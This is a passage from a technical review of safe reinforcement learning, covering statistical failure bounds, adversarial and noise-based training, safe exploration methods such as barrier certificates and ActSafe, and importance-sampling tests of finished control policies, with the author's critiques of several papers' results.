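At δ = 1%, the best lander bound drops to 1.1%, just above the 1% cap that Curcio and colleagues certified for their cart. The tasks are too different to rank the methods by these figures, but the result shows that an ordinary test set of a few thousand runs supports a guarantee of similar strength without a fitted certificate. In the 2026 comparison, the upper figures for Genetic Curriculum were 24% and 45%.

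The 6.7% bound is for a single policy, but Song and Schneider's lander rates are averages over ten seeds. A standard error of 1.20 over ten seeds implies a standard deviation of about 3.8 percentage points between policies. A policy one standard deviation worse than average would fail in 9.0% of runs, well above the bound. Sampling error with 2,500 tests is only about 0.4 points, so most of the uncertainty comes from which policy the training produced, and anyone deploying one of these policies needs a count of that policy's own failures.

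Pooling the ten seeds into 25,000 tests may not be valid either. If every seed had its own independent test set, chance alone would give Genetic Curriculum's lander result a standard error of about 0.05, but the reported error is 0.02. One explanation is that all the seeds were tested on the same 2,500 scenarios and failed many of the same ones, in which case the tests are not independent across seeds.

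### Adversaries that are too strong

RARL's adversary learns to apply the external forces that hurt the agent most. In Song and Schneider's tests, agents trained with RARL did worse than ordinary ones on all five tasks, and on four of them they failed in more than 70% of runs. They argue that such an adversary quickly settles on disturbances too hard for the agent to learn from. Song and Schneider tried three adversary strengths and used one of them for all the tasks, so better tuning might have helped.

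An adversarial curriculum is meant to prevent this by starting with a weak adversary and strengthening it as the agent improves. Sheng and colleagues introduced one such method, Curriculum Adversarial Training, in 2022. Two related methods control the adversary's strength in different ways. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) describes an algorithm that draws a force limit at random and cuts off any push that exceeds it. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) covers drones that must avoid one another. Its method disturbs the agent's observations and increases the disturbance in steps of 0.25.

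CoDE, by Gur and colleagues (2022), applies a similar idea to whole environments, using a second learner to build training tasks suited to the agent's current ability. In Prashant and Easwaran's table, only targeted states had narrower intervals than Curriculum Adversarial Training and CoDE.

PR-MDP's adversary is milder, because it controls the agent's actions only some of the time. Compared with ordinary training, training with this adversary lowered the average failure rate on all four tasks with motor or engine faults and raised it on the obstacle course, where the motors work normally. These results are consistent with the idea that practice under a disturbance helps mainly with similar disturbances later, but the evidence is weak. Only the lander's improvement is as large as two standard errors, and a variant that blends a little of the adversary's choice into every action did worse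 than ordinary training on all five tasks.

### Small noise around a safe controller

The same reasoning supports adding random noise. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) starts from a controller that is safe but far from optimal. The algorithm first copies the controller into a list of states and actions, then adds Gaussian noise to the listed actions and keeps changes that improve the result. If the agent strays too far from every state on the list, the original controller takes over until the agent is close to a listed state again.

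The experiments tested several noise levels on four tasks. In one, a car had to park without touching a wall or an obstacle. With a noise level of 0.0009, the car never crashed but barely improved on the copied controller. With 0.09, it found a shorter route on the other side of the obstacle but crashed an average of 78.8 times in 500 trials. Noise of 0.9 caused many more crashes and lowered the reward.

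On a simulated helicopter, the copied controller's penalty for drifting from its target averaged about 85,000 per episode. Medium noise reduced this to an average of about 36,000 over training, with no crashes in ten training runs of 5,000 episodes each. High noise reduced it to about 15,000 but caused some crashes.

The binomial formula doesn't directly apply to those 50,000 clean episodes, because the policy kept changing. A weaker statement does hold. Let V_t be the chance that episode t ends in a crash, given everything that happened before it. Then

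$$\Pr\Big(\text{no crashes and }\prod_{t}(1-V_t)\le\delta\Big)\le\delta$$

The quantity 1/∏(1 − V_t), set to zero after the first crash, has an expected value of one after every episode, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Unless it does, the crash probabilities V_t in a run without crashes add up to less than ln(1/δ), because V_t ≤ −ln(1 − V_t). At δ = 0.001 this limit is 6.9, which over 50,000 episodes gives an average crash probability below 0.014%. The bound covers the policies used during training, with their noise on, but gives almost no information about the final policy, which may have flown only a few of those episodes.

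In pole balancing at high noise, García and Fernández report 126 failures in the first 4,000 trials and 117 in the last 8,000. The failure rate fell by more than half as the agent learned to stay near the centre, so a single bound computed from all 243 failures would not describe either the early policy or the late one.

García and Fernández's parking experiment also shows that a controller with a good safety record at one noise level can fail at a higher one. The copied controller coped with random steering errors that had a standard deviation of 0.1. When they raised the standard deviation to 0.3 and turned exploration noise off, the car hit the wall repeatedly.

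Training with noise is best suited to systems that will meet the same noise in use, such as a drone in gusty wind. The drone practises recovering from gusts during training, and the trainer doesn't need to estimate where the safety boundary lies. Testing with gusts also samples from the distribution the drone will meet in use, so the correction factor α^H for switching off exploration noise isn't needed. The gusts in training and testing must still match the strength of those in use.

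### Parameter noise against a novelty bonus

Noise can also look safe because the agent has stopped attempting its task. *Safe and Sample-efficient Reinforcement Learning for Clustered Dynamic Environments* (Chen and Liu, 2023) compares parameter noise, redrawn at the start of each episode, with a novelty bonus in training a vehicle to cross an area with 50 moving obstacles. For the bonus, one network learns to predict the output of another, fixed network. Its predictions are poor in states it has rarely seen, and the agent gets extra reward for visiting those states.

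They ran each method with and without a safety filter, which overrides the vehicle's acceleration when it gets too close to an obstacle or approaches one too fast. Collision and success rates are averages over ten training runs of 50 episodes. The last column gives the number of episodes needed to reach a target reward, with a limit of 1,000.

| Training | Collisions | Reached the goal | Episodes needed |
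|---|---|---|---|
| No added exploration | 31.7% | 2.0% | 1,000 |
| Parameter noise | 19.6% | 3.6% | 1,000 |
| Novelty bonus | 47.8% | 5.2% | 1,000 |
| Filter only | 0.8% | 50.2% | 254 |
| Filter and parameter noise | 1.3% | 40.4% | 251 |
| Filter and novelty bonus | 1.4% | 71.4% | 23 |

Without the filter, parameter noise seems much safer than the novelty bonus. But the vehicle trained with noise neither crashed nor arrived in 76.8% of episodes. Chen and Liu observed that, after repeated collisions, the basic agent learned to wait at the bottom of the area, where the obstacles can't reach it, and noise may have left more agents stuck there. (The unfiltered novelty row contains an error, since its three outcomes add up to 102.5%.)

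With the filter on, the type of exploration made almost no difference to safety, so nearly all the safety came from the filter. If the percentages come from 500 episodes, the gap between 0.8% and 1.4% is about three collisions. The type of exploration did make a large difference to learning speed. Training with the novelty bonus, which directs exploration toward unfamiliar states, reached the target about eleven times as fast as training with parameter noise, which was no faster than the filter alone.

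### Testing in order to choose where to train

Another way to find difficult states is to pause training and test the policy. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* (2023) addresses the problem that training for the highest average reward can neglect rare but critical situations. For example, in Song and Schneider's results on the obstacle course, a curriculum method called SPDL earned slightly more reward than Genetic Curriculum (305.9 against 304.3), but its agents failed in 20.9% of tests, compared with 4.0% for Genetic Curriculum.

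*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) explains that deep statistical model checking (DSMC) runs a formal model of the task many times, with the neural network choosing the actions, and estimates how often a stated property holds. An evaluation stage applies DSMC at regular intervals during training and directs further training to the regions where the policy does badly. In experiments on Racetrack, a simplified driving task in which the agent must reach a goal without hitting a wall, the policies became more robust across complex maps and more likely to reach the goal. According to Müller (2022), the method focuses on challenging regions while keeping the training time adequate.

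Checking a region's failure rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 runs by Hoeffding's inequality. With 100 regions, one stage would take about 74,000 runs, and the next round of training would make the estimates out of date. A trainer who only wants to rank the regions can use far fewer runs.

A state can also have a high failure rate because no policy can succeed from it, as when a car is already about to hit the wall, and more practice there won't help. Regret, the gap between the agent's result and the best possible one, is a better measure because it is zero in such states. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, Gros, Müller and colleagues combine regret with restoring the simulator to chosen states so that training can resume from them. According to Scherer (2025), the method had previously proved effective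 only in discrete settings.

*Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (2023) guides training with counterexamples, which show that a policy breaks a safety limit. In probabilistic model checking, a counterexample is usually a set of failing runs whose combined probability exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is 5% and a policy can fail along four routes, with probabilities of 4%, 2%, 0.5% and 0.5%. The first two routes form a counterexample because their probabilities add up to 6%. If training eliminates the 4% route and changes nothing else, the total probability of failure drops to 3% and no counterexample remains. Counterexamples therefore direct training to the most probable failures, but they give no further guidance once the policy meets the limit, even though the agent can still fail.

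### Refining a safety critic without new runs

A safety critic is a network that predicts how much future cost, such as contact with hazards, an action will lead to. If it was trained on few examples of a dangerous situation, it may underestimate the danger. To counter this, *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) deliberately overestimates the probability of failure, but too much caution everywhere can leave the agent with little guidance about which action is better.

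*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Uncertain Safety Critic, which adds most of its caution where its cost predictions are both uncertain and high. After each update, it also assigns new target costs to the most uncertain state–action pairs in the stored data, interpolating from nearby pairs that it predicts with confidence. The agent collects no new data in this step, so if all the confidently predicted neighbours of a dangerous state are safe, interpolation will make that state look safe too.

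The claim in the paper's abstract of about 40% fewer safety violations matches a comparison with an agent that has no safety critic. On CarButton1, a task in which a car must press buttons among hazards, the average cost per episode was 9.50 without a critic and 6.01 with the new one, a 37% reduction. An ordinary critic reached 5.96 and a conservative one 5.57. Averaged over all six tasks, the new critic's cost is 42% lower than with no critic. It is about 1% higher than with an ordinary critic, mostly because of one task where the ordinary critic's agent earned very little reward. The new critic's advantage over an ordinary one is therefore mainly in reward, which was higher on five of the six tasks.

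Removing the refinement step raised the average cost on all six tasks, although on five of them the increase was smaller than the spread that Bethell and colleagues report for either result. On CarButton2, the average cost rose from 6.32 to 8.02.

Average cost is hard to convert into a violation probability. If every unsafe run has a cost of at least 1, the violation probability can't be higher than the average cost. For the simulated running robot HalfCheetah, whose average cost was 0.20, at most 20% of runs would be unsafe, before allowing for sampling error. For CarButton1, the limit is above 100%, so it is useless.

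### Hard cases and the overall failure rate

All the methods that select difficult states change the mix of situations in training, and improvement on that mix may not carry over to deployment. The overall violation probability is a weighted average,

$$V(\pi)=\sum_i w_i\,V_i(\pi)$$

where w_i is the share of deployment runs of type i and V_i is the failure rate on them. Suppose 5% of a robot's runs start in difficult positions, from which it fails 60% of the time, and it fails in 1% of the rest. The overall rate is about 4.0%. Intensive practice cuts the failures from difficult positions to 20%, but the robot gets slightly worse at ordinary runs and now fails in 3.5% of them. A test restricted to the difficult positions would report two thirds fewer failures, while the overall rate has risen to 4.3%.

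Song and Schneider's worst variant, which trained the walker on one failing scenario at a time, may be an example of this. The walker then failed 33.3% of random tests, three times the rate for ordinary training. They also found no fixed set of objectively hard scenarios. An untrained agent could learn a scenario that a trained agent consistently failed, but they struggled to find a single policy that solved all the scenarios. Training can create new failures, so retesting only the old ones would miss them.

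Even when the test is random, its result depends on how the conditions are weighted. The lander's rate of 0.64% depends on how often the benchmark makes an engine fail and how severe the failure is. A real lander could do better if its faults were rarer, or much worse if it had a type of fault missing from the simulator.

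## Experiments on exploring safely while learning

A robot that learns while operating must stay within its safety limit in every run, including the runs meant to locate that limit. The data it collects therefore depend on how cautiously it explores, because it can tighten a bound near the edge of the safe region only by going there.

### The safest policy learns least about the edge

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications* (Huh and Yang, 2020) gives the agent two policies. The safety policy minimizes the probability of breaking the safety rule. The certified region is the set of states from which that probability, under this policy, is at most a tolerance α. The exploratory policy collects the data and takes as much risk as α allows.

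They illustrate the idea with five states in a row, a to e, and two actions, left and right. Moving left from a, b or c is known to be perfectly safe. The agent has never visited d or e, so it assumes that both lead to certain failure. The tolerated probability of a violation is 10%. At c, the safest policy always moves left, so it never reaches d and never tests this assumption. The exploratory policy moves right from c with probability 0.1. Even if d does lead to certain failure, the violation probability from c is 10%, which is within the tolerance. If the agent keeps returning safely from d, d joins the certified region, and the agent can start testing e.

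In larger problems, the agent has to spread its risk over many steps. Huh and Yang do this with a Lyapunov function, which gives every state a risk allowance. The allowance is the current policy's violation probability from that state plus a small amount for each step the run is expected to last from there. Suppose the current policy has a 5% chance of violation, runs last 30 steps on average, and the tolerance is 20%. The unused 15 percentage points then allow half a point of extra risk per step. A new policy is acceptable if, in every state, the expected allowance after its next action is no larger than the current one. Applying this rule at each step shows that the new policy's violation probability can't exceed the starting allowance, which is at most 20%.

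Among the acceptable policies, the safety policy is the least risky and the exploratory policy is the riskiest. The proof assumes the agent has its exact violation probabilities. In the experiments, the agent estimates them from data, so the guarantee has no confidence parameter and can fail.

Huh and Yang calculated the true safe region of their test systems from known dynamics, which let them check the learned regions. The simpler system was a point on a line, controlled through its acceleration. Over 20 training seeds, agents with an exploratory policy identified 44% of the truly safe states on average, compared with 34% for ordinary agents that only tried to stay safe. The share of unsafe states in the learned region was also about 5% higher with the exploratory policy, so some of the extra area was wrongly identified as safe.

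The other test used a simulated two-jointed arm and neural networks. Ordinary agents wrongly classified 7.3% of all states as safe, compared with 4.1% for agents with an exploratory policy. All the agents had random noise added to their actions, but only the exploratory ones also deliberately visited the edge. The result is therefore good evidence that deliberately visiting the edge makes the certified region more accurate.

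The benefit varied widely across the ten seeds. With some seeds, the exploratory policy became almost the same as the safety policy and found little. Huh and Yang suggest training several agents and keeping the best, but choosing the one with the most accurate region requires knowing the true region.

### Kushner's bound and a barrier learned from exploration

Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, learn a policy and a barrier at the same time. Unlike the certificates described earlier, this barrier B is low where the system is safe and high where it isn't. It is never negative and has to meet three conditions:

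- B is at most η at the start state.
- B is at least ν, a number larger than η, at every unsafe state.
- From any state, B rises by at most c per step on average.

Kushner proved in 1967 that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is then at most

$$\frac{\eta+cT}{\nu}$$

To see why, we can stop each run when it first enters the unsafe set, or after T steps. The barrier starts at η or lower and gains at most c per step on average, so its average value at the stopping point is at most η + cT. Its value there is at least ν in runs that reached the unsafe set and at least zero in the others. The fraction of unsafe runs multiplied by ν is therefore at most η + cT.

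With η = 0.01, c = 0.0005, T = 100 and ν = 1, the bound is 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06, so at most 6% of runs are unsafe. The 0.05 is cT, which grows with the number of steps. Over 1,000 steps, the bound for the same barrier rises to 51%, and keeping it at 6% would require a c ten times smaller.

Exploration data enter the calculation in two places. The barrier is a weighted sum of smooth bumps, each centred on a state the agent has visited, with weights fitted to labels of "safe" and "unsafe". The transitions then provide an estimate of c. For any state and action, the method predicts the average next value of B from similar recorded transitions and adds a margin for error. This margin is ε times a limit on the overall size of the barrier, where

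$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{C}{N}}\left(1+\sqrt{2\ln\tfrac{1}{\zeta}}\right)$$

N is the number of sampled transitions, C is 1 for their kernel, and ζ is the confidence parameter. More data reduce ε, which reduces c and tightens the bound.

The table gives their results on seven simulated tasks. The baselines are four established algorithms that penalise the agent when its cost gets too high, and the last two columns show the baseline that earned the most reward.

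| Task | Reported safety probability | Violations in training, by steps | Reward | Cost | Best rival's reward | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.643 | 4,211 in 50,000 | −165 | 7.8 | −120 | 4.2 |
| Mountain car | 0.572 | 342 in 50,000 | 93.0 | 18.2 | 94.0 | 12.8 |
| Pole on a cart | 0.972 | 24 in 200,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Hopper | 0.958 | 5,250 in 600,000 | 3,204 | 0 | 2,992 | 0 |
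| Walker | 0.915 | 7,289 in 600,000 | 3,820 | 0 | 2,042 | 21.2 |
| Ant | 0.729 | 105,113 in 600,000 | 5,820 | 0 | 1,404 | 50.0 |
| Humanoid | 0.872 | 923 in 1,000,000 | 5,483 | 0 | 5,470 | 0 |

The method did well on the walking robots and slightly worse than its best rival on the pendulum and the mountain car. But the test runs are only a weak check on the safety probabilities. All the average costs and run lengths are multiples of 0.2, which suggests five test runs per policy. For the ant, the reported figure allows a violation probability of 27%, and a policy that failed that often would still complete five runs without a violation about 21% of the time.

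The safety probabilities also don't follow from the theorem. For the pole on a cart, N is 2,000 and ζ is 10⁻⁵, so ε is about 0.13. With this kernel, the limit on the barrier's size can't be smaller than ν. A barrier's expected value can't fall from its lowest point, so c has to be at least about 0.13ν. Over the task's 1,000 steps, Kushner's bound is then at least about 130, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Using all 200,000 training steps as samples would only reduce the bound to about 13. Guaranteeing the reported probability of 0.972 would take around 43 billion samples.

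The likely cause is the printed formula for c, which takes the minimum over states. It should take the maximum, because the third condition has to hold in every state. The appendix also appears to use a base-10 logarithm in ε, a smaller error that makes the margin 28% too small.

Even with these corrections, the formula wouldn't reflect how well the agent explored, because ε depends only on the number of samples. Two thousand transitions from the middle of the cart's track give the same margin as two thousand from near its ends, although the first set contains almost no information about the ends. The theorem's error rate comes from the problem of estimating a single average, where the location of the samples doesn't matter, but the agent has to estimate a different average for each state and action.

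Where the samples are does matter for ν. Because the barrier is a sum of bumps around visited states, it is close to zero far from all of them. An unsafe region that the agent has never visited therefore looks as safe as the start state, and the barrier fails its second condition. So the method needs samples from throughout the unsafe set, which an agent that explores safely won't collect.

The agent did collect such samples, since the algorithm corrects an action only once the current state is unsafe, when it looks for the nearest action that leads back to safety. Violations became much rarer during training on some tasks. For the pole on a cart, 90% of them occurred in the first 7% of training. For the pendulum, the first 90% were spread over 82% of training, close to the 90% expected at a constant rate. Majumdar and colleagues didn't compare different ways of exploring, so the falling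 counts may come from the correction, the improving policy or both.

### Going where the model is uncertain

Two other methods limit the expected cost of a run, such as the number of steps a robot spends touching obstacles, instead of the probability that the run violates a safety constraint. The two limits are equivalent only when the cost limit d is zero.

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) follows the same principle as Prajapat and colleagues, trusting only what is safe under every plausible model of the dynamics, but applies it to expected cost. Before each run, the agent rules out any policy whose expected cost would exceed d under the worst model within its error bars. It then picks the remaining policy whose run passes through the most uncertain states. After a set number of runs, it stops exploring and maximises reward.

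Suppose the limit on expected cost is 25. The agent predicts an expected cost between 5 and 15 for one policy and between 10 and 30 for another, so it may run only the first. But if the two policies pass through many of the same states, running the first also improves the predictions for the second, perhaps narrowing its range to between 12 and 22. The agent may then run the second policy too, without having taken a risk on it.

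The choice of uncertain states follows from the mathematics of the cost bound. For a policy π and any plausible model f, the error in the predicted cost is limited by

$$|J_c(\pi,f)-J_c(\pi,f^*)|\ \le\ K\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\lVert\sigma(s_t,a_t)\rVert\Big]$$

Here J_c is the expected cost, f* is the true dynamics, σ is the model's uncertainty about each step, and K collects the constants. The agent tries to maximise the sum on the right, so it runs the safe policy whose cost it can predict least precisely. The new data narrow that prediction most.

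As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every run's policy respects the cost limit. They also prove that after enough runs the agent can predict, to any chosen precision, the cost of every policy within reach. The number of runs needed can be very large because it grows with at least the sixth power of the run length, so doubling the length of a run multiplies the number needed by at least 64.

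Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the search for the worst model, which is usually impossible to do exactly, with a check on M random models. They draw these models before training and trim each one to fit within the error bars as data arrive. A policy is acceptable if its cost in all M models stays below the limit minus a margin.

They also turn exploration into a constraint. The agent maximises reward from the first run, but each run must pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty. If the most rewarding safe policy already does that, the constraint changes nothing. When no safe policy can reach the minimum, learning stops, and the theorem guarantees that the agent can predict the cost of every acceptable policy to within the chosen error.

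With probability at least 1 − 2δ, all the policies the agent runs respect the cost limit. This requires at least one of the M models to be within a distance ζ of the truth, and the margin has to make up for the remaining difference:

$$\Delta_\zeta=\zeta\sqrt{d_x}\,\frac{T^2C_{\max}}{\sigma_w}$$

For a system with four state variables (d_x = 4), random noise of σ_w = 0.1, a cost of at most 1 per step and runs of 100 steps, the margin is 200,000 times ζ. Keeping the margin to at most 1 therefore requires a model accurate to within five millionths everywhere. The number of models that must be drawn at random to get one that accurate grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Even under generous assumptions, the formula might require about 150,000 models for four variables and over three billion for eight. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice. The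 experiments therefore support the method, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to these runs.

### What changed when the exploration changed

The clearest comparison with random exploration uses a version of the cart-and-pole task in which the agent has to swing the pole up from below. The agent earns reward only when the pole is upright and the cart is near the centre, so without a good strategy it may never receive any. As and colleagues compared their method with three others: one that took uniformly random actions during exploration, one that pursued only reward, and one that pursued reward with a bonus for visiting uncertain states.

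Only the two methods that sought out uncertainty learned anything useful, and ActSafe did best. The random agent failed even though it was free to explore unsafely. On three robot navigation tasks with sparse rewards, ActSafe also did much better than the agent that only pursued reward, and broke the cost limit just once.

These experiments measured the agents' reward and cost, but not the width of their cost predictions. The same uncertainty determines that width, so the agents that learned a better model of the relevant states probably had tighter bounds there. A direct test would fix a set of policies, let each exploration method collect the same number of runs, and compare how precisely the resulting models predict the policies' costs.

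On the swing-up task, ActSafe, which explores under a safety limit, learned faster than OPAX, which seeks uncertain states without regard to safety. After a million steps of exploration, the amount ActSafe used, OPAX hadn't learned the dynamics well enough to recover an optimal policy. It did so with 1.25 million steps. According to As and colleagues, the limit kept ActSafe in a smaller region that included the rewarding states, while OPAX spent part of its time learning about places the finished policy would never visit.

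This is an advantage only when a good policy lies inside the region the agent can explore safely. In a simpler test on a pendulum and a cart with only ten exploratory runs, ActSafe stayed within its limits but ended with a lower reward than OPAX.

How long to explore also matters. Vignola and colleagues compared their method on the pendulum with two versions of ActSafe that explored for three or five runs before pursuing reward. Their agent reached a near-optimal policy sooner because it pursued reward while exploring. The constraint made little difference in the first run, since the most rewarding policy already passed through many unfamiliar states. Deliberate exploration becomes more useful later, once the agent mostly revisits familiar states.

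### What changed when the caution changed

Other experiments removed the agent's caution but kept its search for uncertain states. As and colleagues tested a version of their agent that planned with its single best model and ignored the error bars. It broke the safety limits during learning on the pendulum and the cart, while the cautious version had no violations. Vignola and colleagues also found violations on their versions of these tasks when they checked a policy only against the average model.

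The method of enforcing the limit also had a large effect. In robot navigation from camera images, As and colleagues used an optimiser that keeps every policy update inside the limit. When they replaced it with one that penalises policies for exceeding the limit, the number of unsafe episodes rose sharply. Both versions used the same exploration strategy, so the difference came from enforcement. This agrees with Chen and Liu's vehicle experiments, where a safety filter prevented nearly all the collisions however the vehicle explored.

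A low accident count during learning is weak evidence that exploration has tightened the safety guarantee, because an agent can avoid accidents throughout training by staying in the middle of its certified region and learning nothing about the boundary.

The camera-based agents also depart from the theory. They replace the error bars with the disagreement between several neural networks and add a multiple of that disagreement to the predicted cost. As and colleagues choose the multiple by tuning. If all the networks make the same mistake, their disagreement will be small and the agent won't be cautious where it should be.

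Of these methods, only the one by Vignola and colleagues ran on physical hardware. A remote-controlled race car, steered 60 times a second, had to drive around a stack of tyres to a goal. The researchers first trained the agent on recordings of real driving, then let it keep learning on the car. The agent that checked its cost limit against several networks improved on its initial policy and stayed within the limit. A version that used only their average prediction had higher costs.

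The car experiment uses three training seeds and measures cost as the kinetic energy lost in collisions. It compares average cost with a limit, so it doesn't test a predicted violation probability against the number of failed runs. At δ = 0.001, three successes show only that the chance of a training run exceeding its limit is below 90%. Because the two versions differed in caution, it's also unclear how much the exploration constraint contributed to the result.

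### The price of caution near the edge

The five-state example shows how a strict tolerance slows learning. Suppose d is perfectly safe and the agent must confirm, at δ = 0.001, that its violation probability there is at most 10%. By the exact binomial formula, this takes 66 visits without a failure. An agent that moves right from c in one run out of ten needs about 660 runs to make those visits. If the tolerance is 1%, the agent needs 688 visits without a failure but visits d only once every hundred runs, so it needs about 68,800 runs, roughly a hundred times as many.

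The agent can speed this up by moving right more often as its estimate of d improves. If we ignore the correction for checking the estimate repeatedly, it would need roughly 190 runs for a 10% tolerance and 3,500 for 1%. An agent with no safety limit could move right every time and finish in 66 and 688 runs, respectively. In this example, a well-designed cautious agent therefore needs about three to five times as many runs as an agent with no safety limit, but the faster agent would be taking unsafe actions if d turned out to be dangerous.

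Caution also affects where uncertainty remains. When Vignola and colleagues' agent stops learning, its cost predictions are precise for every policy it classifies as safe. Policies just outside that set can still have wide intervals, and some of them may be safe. More runs inside the set may not help much, because the agent has already learned most of what it can from them.

In practice, researchers often get around this by collecting the first data without the safety guarantee. For example, As and colleagues let their camera-based agents train for 200,000 steps, 4% of the total, with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. They argue that this resembles a supervised period before a robot works on its own. In another experiment, the agent practised in one simulator for 300,000 steps before moving to a second with different motors and floor friction. Without caution and the stricter optimiser, it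 didn't always make the move safely.

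## Tests of a finished policy: where to sample

After training ends, the only way to tighten a guarantee is to learn more about the fixed policy. Where we sample still matters a great deal, because a good policy rarely fails and most runs show only that it works in ordinary situations.

If a policy fails with probability V, the standard error of the failure rate observed over N plain runs is √(V(1 − V)/N). Reducing this to 10% of V takes (1 − V)/(0.01V) runs. For a policy that fails once in 10,000 runs on average, that is about a million runs, of which about 100 will fail. A policy ten times as safe takes about ten times as many runs to test to the same relative precision.

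### Weighting the failures

Importance sampling draws dangerous situations more often than they occur in deployment and then corrects the count. Let x stand for everything random about a run, p(x) for its probability in deployment, and q(x) for its probability under the tester's sampler. Let f(x) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. Each failure then counts with the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x):

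$$\hat V=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}w(x_i)\,f(x_i),\qquad x_i\sim q$$

A failure that the sampler draws fifty times too often counts as one fiftieth of a failure. The estimate is right on average, because

$$\mathbb{E}_q[w f]=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)=\sum_x p(x)f(x)=V$$

This holds only if q is above zero for every failure that can occur in deployment. Since f² = f, the variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat V)=\frac1N\Big(\sum_x\frac{p(x)^2f(x)}{q(x)}-V^2\Big)$$

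The variance is zero if the sampler draws only failures, in proportion to how often they occur, because every weight then equals the failure probability V. Building that sampler requires knowing V, but an approximation to it can make most of the runs unnecessary. The approximation is risky if it gives some failure a probability q much smaller than its true probability p, because that failure's term in the sum becomes very large.

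Suppose 1 in 1,000 cart runs has a strong gust, another 1 in 1,000 has a worn bearing, and the rest are ordinary. The policy fails in 8% of gusty runs, 2% of worn-bearing runs and no ordinary runs, so V is 1 in 10,000. The table compares three samplers.

| Sampler | Runs with a gust | Runs with a worn bearing | Variance per run | Runs for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001 | 1,000,000 |
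| Covers both dangers | 50% | 40% | 0.0000002 | 2,000 |
| Nearly misses gusts | 0.001% | 50% | 0.008 | 80,000,000 |

Compared with plain sampling, the good sampler needs 1/500 as many runs. The sampler that almost never samples gusts needs 80 times as many, because each of the rare gust failures it finds has a weight of 100.

The tester would probably not notice the problem. In 2,000 runs, the bad sampler has only a 0.16% chance of producing a gust failure. Without one, the tester would estimate about 0.2 failures per 10,000 runs, with an apparent standard error of about 0.04. The resulting interval is narrow and excludes the true rate of 1 per 10,000. If the sampler never drew gusts, no number of runs would correct the estimate.

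As a simple safeguard, the tester can draw half of the runs from the deployment distribution. As with mixed start states, no weight can then exceed 2, so the tester needs at most about twice as many runs as with plain sampling, however bad the other half is. The exact binomial interval used for plain counts does not apply to weighted runs, and a standard error does not provide a guarantee with a stated δ. Because the weights are bounded, inequalities like Hoeffding's can provide such a guarantee.

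### Mapping the failures with a fitted model

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that looks for a good sampler during the test. The main example is a neural network that finds the runway in camera images for an autonomous cargo aircraft. This network is a perception component rather than a learned policy, but the method needs only inputs and whether each one led to a failure, so it could test a policy in the same way.

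The tester describes each test by a few numbers, here the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway, and supplies their distribution p in normal operation. A Gaussian process fitted to the results so far gives every untested point a predicted failure probability f̂ and an uncertainty σ̂. Each round adds three tests, one for each rule:

- **Uncertainty exploration** picks the point with the highest σ̂, favouring points that are likely in operation.
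- **Boundary refinement** picks the point with the highest f̂(1 − f̂) + 0.1σ̂, again favouring likely points. The product f̂(1 − f̂) peaks where the model predicts failure with probability one half.
- **Failure sampling** draws a point at random from the predicted failure region, in proportion to p.

The preference for likely points fades over the rounds under the exploration and boundary rules, so the tests gradually spread over the whole range.

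Moss and colleagues tried every combination of the three rules on a problem with two separate square failure regions, one less likely than the other. Each combination had 90 tests and five random seeds. Boundary refinement alone misestimated the failure probability by 94%, which they attribute to its concentrating on a single failure region. The error was 22% for failure sampling alone, 4.4% for exploration alone, and 3.6% for all three together. With five seeds and no error bars, the gap between 4.4% and 3.6% could be chance. The failure of boundary refinement is much clearer, and other methods that target an estimated boundary could fail the same way, since the estimate may lack a whole section of the real one.

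With 999 tests, the full method's estimate was within 1% of the true value on two toy problems. Four methods that used the same fitted model but chose where to test without using earlier results were off by 17% to 58%. On a third problem, a plain grid was off by only 0.3%, so the full method, which was off by 0.1%, had little room to improve on it.

The runway detector failed 571 of 999 tests, and its estimated failure probability was 0.58%. Plain sampling would have produced about six failures in 999 runs, which gives an exact binomial interval of about 0.1% to 1.9% at δ = 0.001. The 0.58% estimate may well be more accurate than that interval, but it has no confidence parameter. For systems that always give the same result for the same input, the method uses the fitted model to classify a grid of 250,000 points and adds up the operational probability of the predicted failures. The estimate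 would omit any narrow failure region between the tested points.

For systems with random outcomes, the method divides the weighted failures by the sum of all the weights. The printed formula is flawed because it pools the tests from all three rules, although failure sampling never draws a point outside the predicted failure region. If the prediction is accurate and V is small, each rule adds V to the numerator on average, but failure sampling adds almost nothing to the denominator, so the result is close to 3V/2, which is 50% too high. Calculating every weight from the average of the three rules' probabilities would fix this.

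The tester has to know the operating distribution, and Moss and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on it. The grid is also practical only for a few variables, because 500 values for each of six variables would produce about 16 quadrillion points.

### Training the traffic around a vehicle

A drive through traffic has far more than six variables, because every surrounding driver makes a new decision several times a second. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) therefore train a neural network to choose the dangerous situations. The network controls the traffic around the vehicle under test, whose own software stays fixed.

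Recorded driving data give the probability P(u | s) of each manoeuvre u by the surrounding cars in traffic situation s. If the sampler uses q(u | s) instead, the weight of a whole run is

$$W(x)=\prod_{k}\frac{P(u_k\mid s_k)}{q(u_k\mid s_k)}$$

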